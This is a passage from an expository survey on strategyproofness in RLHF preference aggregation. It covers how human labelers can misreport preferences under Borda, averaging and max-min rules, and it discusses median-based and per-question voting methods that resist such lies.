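Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that each person's contribution to an output's score is roughly the fraction of the other outputs that this person likes less, and that it always lies between 0 and 1. In the rhyming example, labeler 1 could at most choose b over a every time, and a would still win ten comparisons out of eleven.

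But this limit also prevents people who do feel strongly from having more influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company training an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% and each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Showing it would raise average utility by 3.2 units, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out. A low-income student already chooses the grant information every time and has no way to express a stronger preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always choose the option they prefer, no algorithm can reliably recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons. They add that giving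 extreme preferences more weight could also be dangerous.

The Borda count still rewards lies about other options, as Alice's ballot showed earlier. Shah and Micha, in *CSC304 Algorithmic Game Theory & Mechanism Design*, give an example with three voters. Voters 1 and 2 rank the options b, a, c, d, while voter 3 ranks them a, b, c, d. With honest ballots, b wins with 8 points to a's 7. If voter 3 instead submits a, c, d, b, then b drops to 6 points and a wins. A labeler could do the same by choosing c and d over b whenever those pairs came up, while still answering truthfully about a and b, the two options with a real chance of winning.

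If everyone uses this tactic, the result can be bad for all of them. Suppose a fourth voter agrees with voter 3, and each voter moves the rival favourite to last place. Options a and b then get 6 points each, and c wins with 8, even though all four voters prefer both a and b to c. According to Shah and Micha, Borda's response to critics was that his scheme was "intended only for honest men".

Lies that benefit a voter seem fairly easy to find under the Borda count. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's utilities but only partial information about other voters' preferences, such as the margins between pairs of candidates. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count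 to their voters' benefit. They did much worse against instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, although a voter with full information could often exploit that rule.

These elections were deliberately small, because one voter can almost never change the result of a large one. The comparison between rules also depends on which preferences are common. *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* (Teplova and Ianovski, 2022) avoided that dependence by comparing rules case by case. It studied shortened versions of the Borda count and rules that give one point to each of a voter's top few options. With one exception, this approach could not meaningfully rank the rules by how easily voters can manipulate them.

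*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* gives conditions under which pooled RLHF works as a strategyproof vote. One condition is that the finished model chooses between the same pairs of options that labelers judged. The Borda problem arises when training uses answers about many pairs to find one best output, because a false answer about b and d can then determine whether a or b wins.

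### Limits on what people can report

The comparison between averaging and max-min depends more on how large reports can be than either set of examples suggests. Suppose labelers report a utility for every output and can name any number. Under averaging, one labeler can make their favourite output win by claiming a utility of a million from it. Under max-min, a labeler can subtract a million from all their utilities and appear worst off whatever the model does, so the trainer maximises that labeler's utility alone. Under either rule, one person can control the outcome until somebody else reports a more extreme number.

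In the earlier example with outputs P to T, three labelers had different favourites but all found S acceptable. Now suppose there are ten labelers of each type and every report must lie between 0 and 1. One labeler who favours P reports 1 for P and 0 for everything else.

| Output | Average, all honest | Average, one lie | Lowest, all honest | Lowest, one lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2 | **0.2** |
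| Q | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0 |
| S | **0.60** | **0.58** | **0.6** | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging still selects S, while max-min switches to P if it must select a single output. Averaging would switch to P only if six of the ten labelers who favour P told this lie. Under max-min, mixing outputs again weakens the veto, but adding honest labelers with the same three tastes still does not reduce the lie's effect.

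When k labelers' utilities are averaged on a scale from 0 to 1, one liar can overturn a lead of at most 1/k. A labeler who prefers b to a would honestly report at least as high a utility for b, and lying can raise the difference to at most 1. The lie therefore moves the gap between the two averages by no more than 1/k, and average welfare falls by less than that. With a thousand labelers, the loss is below 0.001.

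This protection depends on having many labelers. If there are only three, one of each type, the same lie also succeeds under averaging, because S drops to 0.4 and P stays at 0.5. Averaging also does little against people who exaggerate in the same direction. If a tenth of the labelers share a preference and all push their reports to the ends of the range, they can overturn a lead of up to 0.1, and, as under max-min, they might not need to organise to do so.

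If all thirty labelers report 1 for their favourite and 0 for the rest, averaging produces a tie between P, Q and R, and average welfare falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The tie under max-min also includes T. So averaging is about as vulnerable as max-min when reports are unlimited, but a fixed range and a large number of labelers protect it much better against a single liar.

### An egalitarian rule that resists lying

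Some egalitarian rules other than max-min training are strategyproof. Chandramouli and Sethuraman (2011), in *Groupstrategyproofness of the Egalitarian Mechanism for Constrained Rationing Problems*, study how to divide a single commodity without money, as in the distribution of emergency supplies. Each person has single-peaked preferences over their own amount, with the peak at their ideal amount. The rule they study, proposed by Bochet and colleagues, makes the amounts as equal as possible without wasting anything.

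In the simplest case, there is one supply to divide. Each person's allowance rises from zero at the same rate until it reaches their ideal amount or the supply runs out. Suppose three people want 2, 5 and 9 hours of a tutor's time, but only 10 hours are available. The first person gets 2 hours, and the other two get 4 hours each.

The third person gains nothing by claiming to want 12 hours, because the supply still runs out when the allowance reaches 4. Claiming to want less than 4 would only make that person drop out sooner. The first person already has the ideal amount. The second and third can't gain by conspiring either, since one of them gets more only if somebody else accepts less. Chandramouli and Sethuraman prove that in the general case, with many suppliers and recipients and restrictions on who can deal with whom, no coalition can misreport its members' ideal amounts in a way that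 helps some of them and hurts none.

The rule equalises hours rather than satisfaction, and this is essential. Suppose the tutor instead applied max-min to reported utilities, and each person's utility fell by one for every hour they were short.

| Rule | Hours if all are honest | Hours if the third person claims to want 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise hours, up to each person's ideal | 2, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
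| Maximise the lowest reported utility | 0, 3, 7 | 0, 1.5, 8.5 |

Under max-min, the lie raises the third person's time from 7 hours to 8.5, close to the true ideal of 9. If utility falls with the square of the shortfall, averaging produces the same hours as max-min in both columns, so it does no better. The egalitarian rule is more resistant to exaggeration than averaging in this setting, because it compares amounts the tutor can observe and uses reports only to decide when someone has had enough.

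The protection doesn't cover everything people might report. In one version of the model, suppliers must meet all demand exactly and also report which recipients they can serve. A supplier who wants to provide 1 unit but has links to two recipients, each needing 1 unit, may have to provide 2. Hiding one link reduces this to the 1 unit the supplier wants to provide. When recipients also act strategically and their demands need not be met exactly, no individual can gain by hiding links, and neither can a coalition made up only of suppliers or only of recipients.

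In a rationing problem, as in the division of goods, each person cares only about their own share. This is the most important feature of the setting, and a shared model lacks it because all labelers get the same policy. If they disagree about how cautious the model should be, the trainer cannot give one of them a caution level of 2 and another a level of 9. There are no separate amounts to equalise, and equalising distances from people's ideals leads back to the midpoint of the extremes, which labelers can manipulate.

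Some of the other features could carry over to AI training. A trainer could ask people only for their ideal points and ignore how strongly they feel, as when taking a median. If a company trained a separate version of the model for each group and had to divide a fixed amount of training time between them, the problem would be much more like rationing, provided each group cared only about its own version.

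A trainer with one shared model can also equalise labelers' chances of determining the policy instead of their satisfaction. Random dictatorship with equal probabilities does this and is strategyproof.

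## The view that truthfulness can be built into training, at a cost in welfare

Random dictatorship removes every reason to lie, but it uses only one labeler's preferences, so the model may suit that person and nobody else. Kleine Buening and colleagues asked how much welfare a trainer has to give up to get truthful reports. If labelers can have any preferences, the trainer can lose almost all of it. If the trainer can adjust each feature of the model without affecting the others, a method based on the median may lose much less, though it leaves labelers a small reason to misreport.

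### What the trainer and the labelers can do

Each of k labelers answers n comparisons. The trainer picks the pairs in advance and collects all the answers before training begins, so a labeler controls only their own answers. As before, labelers differ only in the weights they give to d known features. The trainer wants to maximize average utility and treats the labelers as representative of the people the model will serve.

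Labelers care about the finished policy, not how accurately the trainer estimates their reward functions, so they gain nothing from a lie that changes the estimates but not the policy. The trainer also doesn't pay anyone for honesty. This rules out the usual remedy in economics, charging people for the effect their reports have on others, but it matches how most companies collect feedback.

### At most 1/k of the best welfare

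In this setting, every strategyproof method has a worst-case approximation ratio of at most 1/k, where k is the number of labelers. With 100 labelers, such a method may achieve only 1% of the best possible welfare. More data does not raise this limit, because the result holds even if the trainer knows every reported reward function exactly.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an output with its own unique feature, so a labeler's weights are the utilities they get from the outputs. Each voter becomes a labeler who gets utility 1 from their favourite, 0.99 from their second choice, and close to 0 from each of the rest, decreasing in the order of their ranking. Any strategyproof training method then gives a strategyproof voting rule, because if a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, the corresponding labeler could gain by answering as if they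 had the weights that match that false ranking.

For policies that do not use chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only two possibilities: the method always follows the same labeler, or it never produces more than two of the outputs. Both can go badly wrong. Here is a case with five labelers. (The utilities correct a misprint in the March 2025 preprint.)

| Output | Labeler 1 | Each of labelers 2 to 5 | Total |
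|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0.99 | 1 | **4.99** |
| c | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.97 |
| d | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A method that always follows labeler 1 produces a, for a total utility of 1 when 4.99 was available. As the second choice's utility approaches 1, the ratio of the achieved total to the available total approaches 1/5, or 1/k with k labelers. Swapping the labelers in the table gives the same result for a method that always follows a different labeler.

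A method that can produce only two outputs can do even worse. Suppose it is limited to c and d, and all five labelers agree that a is best, followed by b, c and d. Output a would give them a total of 5, but the method can give them at most 0.05, by choosing c.

Language models sample their answers, so the bound also has to cover randomized policies. The preprint extends the proof with an example in which every labeler has a different favourite, but all share a second choice worth almost 1. Producing the shared second choice would give a total of nearly k, while producing anyone's favourite gives about 1. Random dictatorship never produces the shared choice, and rules limited to two outputs are unlikely to include it when many outputs could fill that role.

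This step has a gap because Gibbard's 1978 theorem on rules that use chance also allows other rules that depend on a single voter. For example, a trainer could draw one labeler at random and then toss a coin between that labeler's top two outputs. Nobody gains by lying about their top two, and in the preprint's example, the shared second choice now comes up half the time. With ten labelers, this rule achieves about 55% of the best welfare in that example, while the bound permits only 10%.

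The bound still holds, because a different example establishes it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes strategyproof rules using menus, as in the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem sketched earlier, except that the items can include lotteries. Dividing all of a labeler's utilities by 100 doesn't change their favourite item on the menu, so, ties aside, it can't change the policy either.

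If k labelers each get utility from a different output and none from the others, at least one of these outputs has a probability of 1/k or less. If the utilities of everyone except the labeler who likes that output then shrink to almost nothing, the policy does not change, but nearly all the possible welfare now depends on an output that appears at most 1/k of the time.

This argument also shows where the welfare loss comes from. A strategyproof method cannot respond to how strong a labeler's preferences are overall, because anybody could fake that strength. It therefore treats someone with a lot at stake the same as someone who hardly cares. When no utility is negative, random dictatorship with equal probabilities always achieves at least 1/k of the optimal welfare, so nobody can prove a limit below 1/k for such cases.

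The worst case requires an unlucky pattern of preferences, such as a dictator everyone else disagrees with or one labeler with almost everything at stake. Labelers who mostly agree would lose little even under random dictatorship. Some researchers have instead relaxed the demand for truthfulness. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls strict strategyproofness too restrictive in most cases, citing Kleine Buening and colleagues, and limits how much a group can gain when all groups misreport to their own advantage. In that model, each group cares only about how often the policy produces its favourite output, and does best to name that favourite truthfully.

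Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the stronger requirement that honesty be nearly the best strategy whatever the others report, but they restrict the set of policies the trainer can produce.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Their algorithm is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate. It works as follows:

1. For each labeler, find the weights that make that labeler's answers most probable.
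2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence set containing all the weights that the answers leave plausible. The set is narrow for features on which the compared outputs differed a lot and wide for features on which they hardly differed.
3. Pick one list of weights from each labeler's confidence set and take the median separately for each feature. Do this for every possible selection, and collect all the resulting medians.
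4. Score each policy by its expected reward under whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Step 4 makes the method pessimistic. It prevents the trainer from choosing a policy that looks good only because of errors in the estimates.

Suppose three labelers care about an assistant's warmth and level of detail. The trainer can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1.

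| | Weight on warmth | Weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Labeler 3 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Median | **0.3** | **0.5** |

If the estimates are exact, each confidence set contains a single list of weights and there is only one median. Both of its entries are positive, so the trainer makes the assistant as warm and as detailed as possible. Labeler 3, who dislikes warmth, might exaggerate by reporting −4 instead of −0.4, but the median weight on warmth would stay at 0.3. Under averaging, the same lie would turn the total weight on warmth from 0.8 to −2.8, and the assistant would become as cold as possible.

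### Each feature as a separate vote

The algorithm's guarantees depend on an assumption about which policies are possible. Each policy has an average level of each feature over all the prompts it will receive. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the achievable combinations of these averages fill a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. If the features are warmth and detail, the box is a rectangle, and the assistant can be warm and detailed, warm and brief, cold and detailed, cold and brief, or anything in between.

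Utility is the sum of each feature's level times its weight. When each feature can vary independently within a fixed range, the best policy therefore sets features with positive weights to their maximum and features with negative weights to their minimum, regardless of the size of the weights. Once the estimates are exact, the trainer needs only the sign of each median weight. With an odd number of labelers and no zero weights, most labelers' weights have the same sign as the median, so the algorithm amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

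As with the median on a line, a labeler who misreports a weight can never move that feature in the direction they want. They also have no reason to sacrifice one feature to gain influence over another, because in a box the level of one feature doesn't limit the others.

With an even number of labelers, a labeler can gain by misreporting if the trainer averages the two middle values to get the median. If two labelers have weights of 1 and −2, the median is −0.5, but the first labeler could raise it to 0.5 by claiming a weight of 3. The trainer can prevent this by always using the lower of the two middle reports, or always the higher.

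Without the box, taking the median no longer ensures honest reporting. In the earlier examples, output a has directness 1/2 and reassurance 1/2, while output b has directness 3/4 and no reassurance. The trainer can use only these two outputs and mixtures of them.

| | Weight on directness | Weight on reassurance | Utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
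| Labeler 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Labeler 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Median, all honest | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0.75 |
| Median if labeler 1 reports (3, 0) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.75 | **1.875** |

By exaggerating, labeler 1 switches the policy from a to b and gains 0.25, while labeler 2 loses everything. The lie works without changing the sign of either median, because the trainer has to trade directness against reassurance and that tradeoff depends on the size of the medians.

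A box containing both outputs would also contain a policy with directness 3/4 and reassurance 1/2. All three labelers would like that policy at least as much as a or b. The trainer would choose it, and labeler 1 would gain nothing by misreporting.

The same assumption lets the algorithm avoid the 1/k bound. In the proof of that bound, every output has its own feature, and producing one output more often means producing another less often. A box rules out such conflicts between features, though labelers may still disagree about whether each feature should be higher or lower.

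### What a liar can still gain

When the trainer has to estimate the weights, honesty is only approximately the best strategy. In the warmth example, if each estimate could be off by up to 0.35 in either direction, Labeler 2's weight of 0.3 could be anything from −0.05 to 0.65, and so could the median. A warm assistant might be slightly harmful and a cold one might be very harmful, so the pessimistic trainer sets warmth to 0.

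Labeler 2 prefers more warmth. By answering as if the weight were 0.9, labeler 2 raises the median's range to between 0.55 and 1.25. The trainer then sets warmth to 1, and labeler 2 gains 0.3. The lie helps only because labeler 2's true weight is smaller than the margin of error. Someone with a weight of 0.5 would exceed the margin without exaggerating. Better data shrinks the margin and so reduces the possible gain from lying.

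Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a general limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i's gain from misreporting is at most

constant × κ_i × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each labeler answers, k is the number of labelers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The logarithm grows slowly, so the limit is roughly κ_i√(d/n), which halves if each labeler answers four times as many comparisons.

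The remaining symbol, κ_i, is the coverage coefficient. It measures how well the pairs shown to labeler i reveal what that labeler would think of any policy the trainer might produce:

κ_i = maximum over π of √(z_πᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ z_π)

In this formula, z_π lists the policy's average feature levels, and the matrix Σ_i records how much the paired outputs differed in each feature and which differences tended to occur together. With only one feature, κ_i is the most extreme achievable level divided by the typical difference within a pair. If levels run from −1 to 1 and paired outputs typically differ by 1, κ_i is 1. If they typically differ by only 0.1, κ_i is 10, and the trainer needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

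The coefficient also tends to grow with the number of features. When paired outputs differ by about 1 in each of d unrelated features, κ_i is about √d, because a corner of the box is that far from its centre. The limit on the gain then grows in proportion to d, rather than √d as the expression √(d/n) alone would imply.

The maximum in the formula runs over all policies because a lie might lead the trainer to a policy far from the best one. Most guarantees for learning from existing data require good coverage of only the best policy. If the trainer asked only that honesty be nearly the best strategy when everyone else is honest, the trainer would need coverage of the policy that honest reports produce. Labelers cannot change κ_i, because it depends on the pairs they see, not on their answers.

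### How much welfare the method loses

The second guarantee compares the algorithm's policy with the one that maximises average utility. If all labelers are honest, the loss in welfare is, with high probability, at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k × κ* × √(d/n)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term allows for the difference between the median and the average of the labelers' weights. The second allows for errors in estimating those weights, and κ* is the coverage of the welfare-maximising policy in whichever labeler's data covers it worst. The preprint argues that the same limit applies if labelers exaggerate to their own advantage. A sensible exaggeration keeps the true sign of each weight and merely moves it clear of the margin of error, as labeler 2's did.

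An example with four features illustrates how these rates behave. Each feature runs from −1 to 1, and paired outputs differ by about 1 in each, so both coverage factors are 2. Each labeler's weights are limited to a total size of 1, measured as before, so utilities lie between −2 and 2.

| Labelers (k) | Comparisons each (n) | Limit on a liar's gain | Loss from using the median | Loss from estimation |
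|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

These figures omit the constants, so they show how the limits change, not how much a real system would lose. Even so, the last column is discouraging. A limit of 4 or 10 guarantees nothing, because no two policies can differ by more than 4 in average utility. With 100 labelers, each person must answer four million comparisons before the estimation loss falls to the level of the median loss.

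The factor of k in the estimation term is probably an artefact of the proof, which adds up the errors in all the labelers' estimates. A median cannot move further than the largest error among the numbers it summarises. Using this would replace k with roughly √d when the data covers all features equally well. The 4 in the third row would become 0.08. The preprint's limit also keeps the factor of k when all labelers want exactly the same thing, even though extra labelers then only add information about the same preferences.

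The omitted constants may matter more. The estimation error in the proof includes a factor of 2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB), where LB is the largest utility any labeler can get from an output in the model. The factor is about 9.5 when LB is 2, as in the table, and about 150 when it is 5. Labelers with very strong preferences choose the same way almost every time, so their answers reveal little about exactly how strong those preferences are. Some estimation loss is unavoidable, though, because every method loses at least on the order of √(d/n) in the worst case, as Kleine Buening and colleagues note.

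### Whether a language model's features fill a box

A box with 20 features has more than a million corners, and each corner is a combination of extremes that some policy would have to achieve. Many features of text conflict. For example, an answer that covers every exception is hard to keep short, and one that states its conclusions firmly cannot also express much doubt.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* models a trained system that faces a series of choices, each between two options. Its main theorem shows that the achievable feature levels form a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments together. Each choice contributes one segment, which points along the difference between its two options. The zonotope is therefore a box only if the options in every choice differ in a single feature, or if the designer can redefine the features so that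 they do.

One ordinary prompt can break this condition. Suppose that most choices concern either warmth or detail, but one prompt offers a warm, detailed answer and a cold, brief one. A system that chooses the warm answer also becomes more detailed, so it cannot be both as warm and as brief as possible. If such prompts are rare, the set of achievable combinations is still close to a box, and anyone who lies to exploit the missing corners would probably gain little. But the guarantees of Kleine Buening and colleagues do not cover sets that are only nearly boxes.

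The assumption that the features are known is also a problem. In a language model, the obvious candidates are the numbers the network computes internally for each output, and there are often thousands of them. A labeler who answers a few hundred comparisons cannot reveal thousands of weights. The designer's choice of features can also change the median, and therefore the outcome, even if every labeler is honest. Averaging gives the same policy whether the designer describes answers by warmth and detail or by the sum and the difference of the two, but the median may not.

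The preprint contains no experiments, and the published abstract (NeurIPS 2025) mentions none. Experiments could show how much these problems matter. The guarantees also extend to models that act over several steps, under the same kind of box assumption.

### Small groups with strong preferences

The most serious problem for the welfare guarantee is that the median can differ from the average no matter how many labelers there are. The preprint derives its √(d/k) term from a lemma stating that the median and average of a random sample approach each other at that rate. The lemma holds if the population's median and average are equal, as they are when preferences spread symmetrically around a central value. When preferences are lopsided, the lemma fails because the sample median approaches the population's median, the sample average approaches the population's average, and those two values differ.

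Suppose an assistant's use of tables can range from −1 (never) to 1 (whenever possible). Nine-tenths of its users slightly prefer tables, with a weight of 0.1. The other tenth use screen readers that handle tables badly, and their weight is −2. The average weight is −0.11, so average utility is highest, at 0.11, when the assistant never uses tables. But the median weight is 0.1, so the algorithm uses tables whenever possible, and average utility is −0.11. Adding more labelers with the same split of preferences doesn't change this result.

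Pooled comparisons neglect minorities with strong preferences in the same way, as the Pell Grant example showed. The median method first estimates how strongly each labeler feels and then, in a box with good data, keeps only the direction of the preference.

If different minorities care about different features, this neglect can make everyone worse off. Suppose there are ten features and ten groups of equal size. Each group has a weight of −2 on one feature, different for each group, and 0.1 on the other nine. The median is 0.1 for every feature, so the trainer sets them all to 1. Each labeler gains a total of 0.9 from nine features and loses 2 from the tenth, for a utility of −1.1. Setting every feature to −1 would give everyone 1.1.

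Such failures require fairly specific conditions. The median of any set of numbers lies within one standard deviation of the average, so the two can have opposite signs only if the average is no larger in magnitude than the standard deviation. Where people broadly agree about a feature, the median and the average select the same end of its range. In a box, a trainer with enough data therefore reaches the best policy as long as the median and the average have the same sign for every feature, even if they are not equal.

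A designer who knew about the problem with tables could also correct for it in advance by adding phantom votes, as in Moulin's generalised median. If 90 labelers favoured tables and 10 opposed them, 81 phantom votes against would be enough to reverse the outcome. The rule would still be strategyproof, but the designer would have to know how much the outcome mattered to the minority without relying on what its members say.

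### A smaller price in regression

Truthfulness requires a much smaller loss of welfare in some related problems. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, studied a model that predicts a number for each person from publicly known features. Each person reports their number and wants the prediction to be close to the true one. The designer wants to minimize the total squared error. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, does this when people are honest, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate.

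In the simplest version, the model predicts the same number for everyone, such as the level of caution in the earlier example. Using the median instead of the average at most doubles the squared error. Suppose 51 people want 0 and 50 want 1. The median is 0, which gives a total squared error of 50, while the average gives about 25.2.

For a model with d adjustable coefficients, Huang and colleagues give a strategyproof method whose squared error is at most d + 1 times the minimum. The best earlier guarantee for deterministic methods grew with the number of people. Their method minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors, as the median does, and gives more weight to people whose predictions the model can change more. The weights depend only on public features, so no one can alter them by lying. The squares of the weights always add up to d, so the guarantee does not depend on the number of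 people. No other deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee a smaller multiple, and neither can a random choice among such methods.

Other ways of randomising can help, depending on how people's dissatisfaction grows with error. If it grows in proportion to the error, the trainer can randomly draw about half as many people as there are coefficients, then minimise everyone's squared error while fitting the drawn people's reports exactly. The people drawn cannot improve on an exact fit, and the others have little influence. With ten coefficients, this lowers the guaranteed multiple from 11 to about 1.83. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error, randomising does not help and the best multiple is still 11.

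Truthfulness sacrifices less welfare in regression than in RLHF, partly because regression limits the differences in what people have at stake. A person's complaint depends only on the distance between the prediction and the truth, and the designer measures total error by the same distances. No one can therefore care a hundred times as much as someone else about an error of the same size, whereas the 1/k bound for RLHF allows such differences. In the simplest regression problem, the trainer also uses the median itself as the prediction, so a small gap between the median and the average causes only a small error. In a box, the RLHF trainer uses only the median's sign, so if the median and the average fall on opposite sides of zero, even a small gap can send a feature to the wrong end of its range.

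## The view that voting question by question avoids most of the cost

The median method in effect holds a separate vote on each feature, which works only if the trainer can adjust every feature independently. A trainer could instead hold a separate vote on each question the model will face. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, which Wojtowicz, Si, Doshi-Velez and Procaccia released in August 2026, proves that such votes are strategyproof even when features conflict. On four sets of real preferences, one rule of this kind achieved between 58% and 84% of the highest possible average welfare. In the worst case, however, it can leave people worse off on average than a coin toss would.

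### One vector for everyone's welfare

In this model, every question offers two options, and a labeler's utility is again a weighted sum of features. For question z, write p_z for the probability that the system picks the first option, and α_z for the features of the first option minus those of the second. Labeler n, with weights θ_n, gains α_z · θ_n when the system picks the first option instead of the second. (The dot means multiplying each feature difference by its weight and adding up.) Compared with tossing a coin on every question, labeler n's welfare is

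average over z of (p_z − 1/2)(α_z · θ_n)

The weights θ_n are the same for every question, so they can come outside the average:

θ_n · ψ, where ψ = average over z of (p_z − 1/2) α_z

Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ the impact vector. It has one entry per feature and contains everything about the system that affects anyone's welfare. If two systems have the same impact vector, each labeler is as well off on average under one as under the other, even if the systems answer particular questions differently.

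The achievable vectors form the zonotope described earlier. This set is convex because a system can achieve any mixture of two achievable vectors by mixing the probabilities that produce them. Finding the policy with the highest average welfare therefore means maximising a linear function over a convex set, which standard methods can do however many parameters the model has.

The three labelers from the median example weight warmth and detail differently. Suppose the system faces three questions equally often, and the options differ by 1 in each feature mentioned. The table shows how much each labeler gains from the first option.

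| Question | Labeler 1: (0.9, −0.2) | Labeler 2: (0.3, 0.5) | Labeler 3: (−0.4, 0.6) | Votes for the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, or cold | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 2 of 3 |
| Detailed, or brief | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 of 3 |
| Warm and detailed, or cold and brief | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 of 3 |

The last question links warmth to detail, so the possible combinations of the two do not form a box. If the system always picks the first option, the impact vector is (1/3, 1/3), and the labelers gain about 0.23, 0.27 and 0.07 over a coin toss. No other policy gives them a higher average gain.

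### A separate vote on each question

To hold a vote, the trainer only needs to know which of two options each labeler prefers, not how strongly. A rule then turns the votes on each question into a probability of picking the first option. Wojtowicz and colleagues require that an extra vote for an option never make it less likely to be chosen, and that an option with unanimous support always be chosen. The trainer could use majority rule, give some labelers more votes than others, or make risky answers need a two-thirds majority. The rule can vary by question.

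Every such scheme is strategyproof. A labeler's welfare is a sum with one term per question, and the labeler's report affects each term only through the vote on that question. Voting for the less preferred option can never help, so the best report is an honest one, which casts a sincere vote on every question. Exaggeration has no effect because it doesn't change which option the labeler prefers. Other strategyproof rules exist, and nobody has yet found an explicit description of the full set.

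The result depends on each question having only two options, which is also why it does not conflict with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Once a question has three or more possible answers, the theorem applies unless something restricts the labelers' preferences. A language model can usually answer a prompt in many ways, so the result fits a chatbot less well than a system that chooses which of two patients receives a kidney.

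Separate votes can also work against each other. Suppose the three labelers instead have weights of (1, −2), (−2, 1) and (2, 2). Majorities of two to one then favour warm answers in the first vote, detailed answers in the second, and cold, brief answers over warm, detailed ones in the third. The third decision cancels the other two, so the impact vector is zero and every labeler does exactly as well as with a coin toss. Always choosing the first option would have given an average gain of 0.22, although two of the three labelers would have been worse off.

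### Random dictatorship in a single model

Random dictatorship draws one labeler and answers every question as that labeler would. On average, the labelers do just as well if the system draws a new labeler for each question. An option's probability then equals its share of the votes, or its weighted share if some labelers are more likely to be drawn. Random dictatorship is therefore a special case of voting by question. In the example with weights on warmth and detail, it picks the first option with probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1, and each labeler gets two-thirds of the best policy's gain.

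A company could train one model instead of training a separate model for each labeler and drawing lots between them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every impact vector inside the convex set corresponds to one set of feature weights, for a model that picks options by the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example, those weights are about 1.145 for both warmth and detail. The model gives the warm answer 76% of the time, the detailed answer 76% of the time, and the warm, detailed answer 91% of the time. The lottery's figures are 67%, 67% and 100%, but every labeler's average welfare is the same. If the target lies on the edge of the convex set, as when all labelers agree about everything, the model can only approach it, with larger and larger weights.

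The designer has to fix each labeler's probability before seeing any reports. The first version of Wojtowicz and colleagues' paper also required the designer to announce these probabilities. The revised version drops this condition because honesty is the best strategy whatever the probabilities are.

Random dictatorship also gives minorities a say, which majority voting does not. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses an earlier proposal to average everyone's weights and use the result to decide questions about self-driving cars. Its model has a majority and a minority, and the members of each group share one list of weights. Every list has the same overall size, so nobody can exaggerate just by reporting larger numbers.

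Suppose a minority of 40% cares about one feature and the majority about another. If both groups report honestly, averaging their reports lets the minority win about 37% of the questions on which they disagree. But the majority can report a weight of 0.75 on its own feature and −0.67 on the minority's, which cancels the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever each group's report is its best response to the other's. Random dictatorship would give the minority 40% of disputes, and neither group could gain by lying. A majority vote on each question is also strategyproof, but the minority would win no disputes.

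The usual complaint about random dictatorship, which Feffer and colleagues repeat, is that it leaves "too much to chance" and ignores everyone except the person drawn. This complaint applies less to a single model that reproduces the lottery's average results, because no one person determines all its behaviour and luck evens out over many questions. That is less reassuring for someone affected by only one decision, such as a patient waiting for a kidney.

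### Pooled training as a vote

Basic RLHF, which fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons, can produce the same model without anyone intending to hold a vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a system that faces the same mix of questions as the labelers judged and uses the fitted reward function directly to choose between options. Its impact vector is the same as if it copied a randomly drawn labeler's answer to each question, because maximum likelihood adjusts the weights until the model's choices have the same average features as the labelers' choices.

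If the three labelers in the example judge all three questions and always pick the option they prefer, pooled training finds the same weights of 1.145. Pooled RLHF is then a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof. If different people judge different questions, pooled RLHF is still a strategyproof vote, but labelers' influence varies from question to question. The proof assumes each labeler's share of the data is fixed, so labelers who could choose how many comparisons to make might gain influence by making more.

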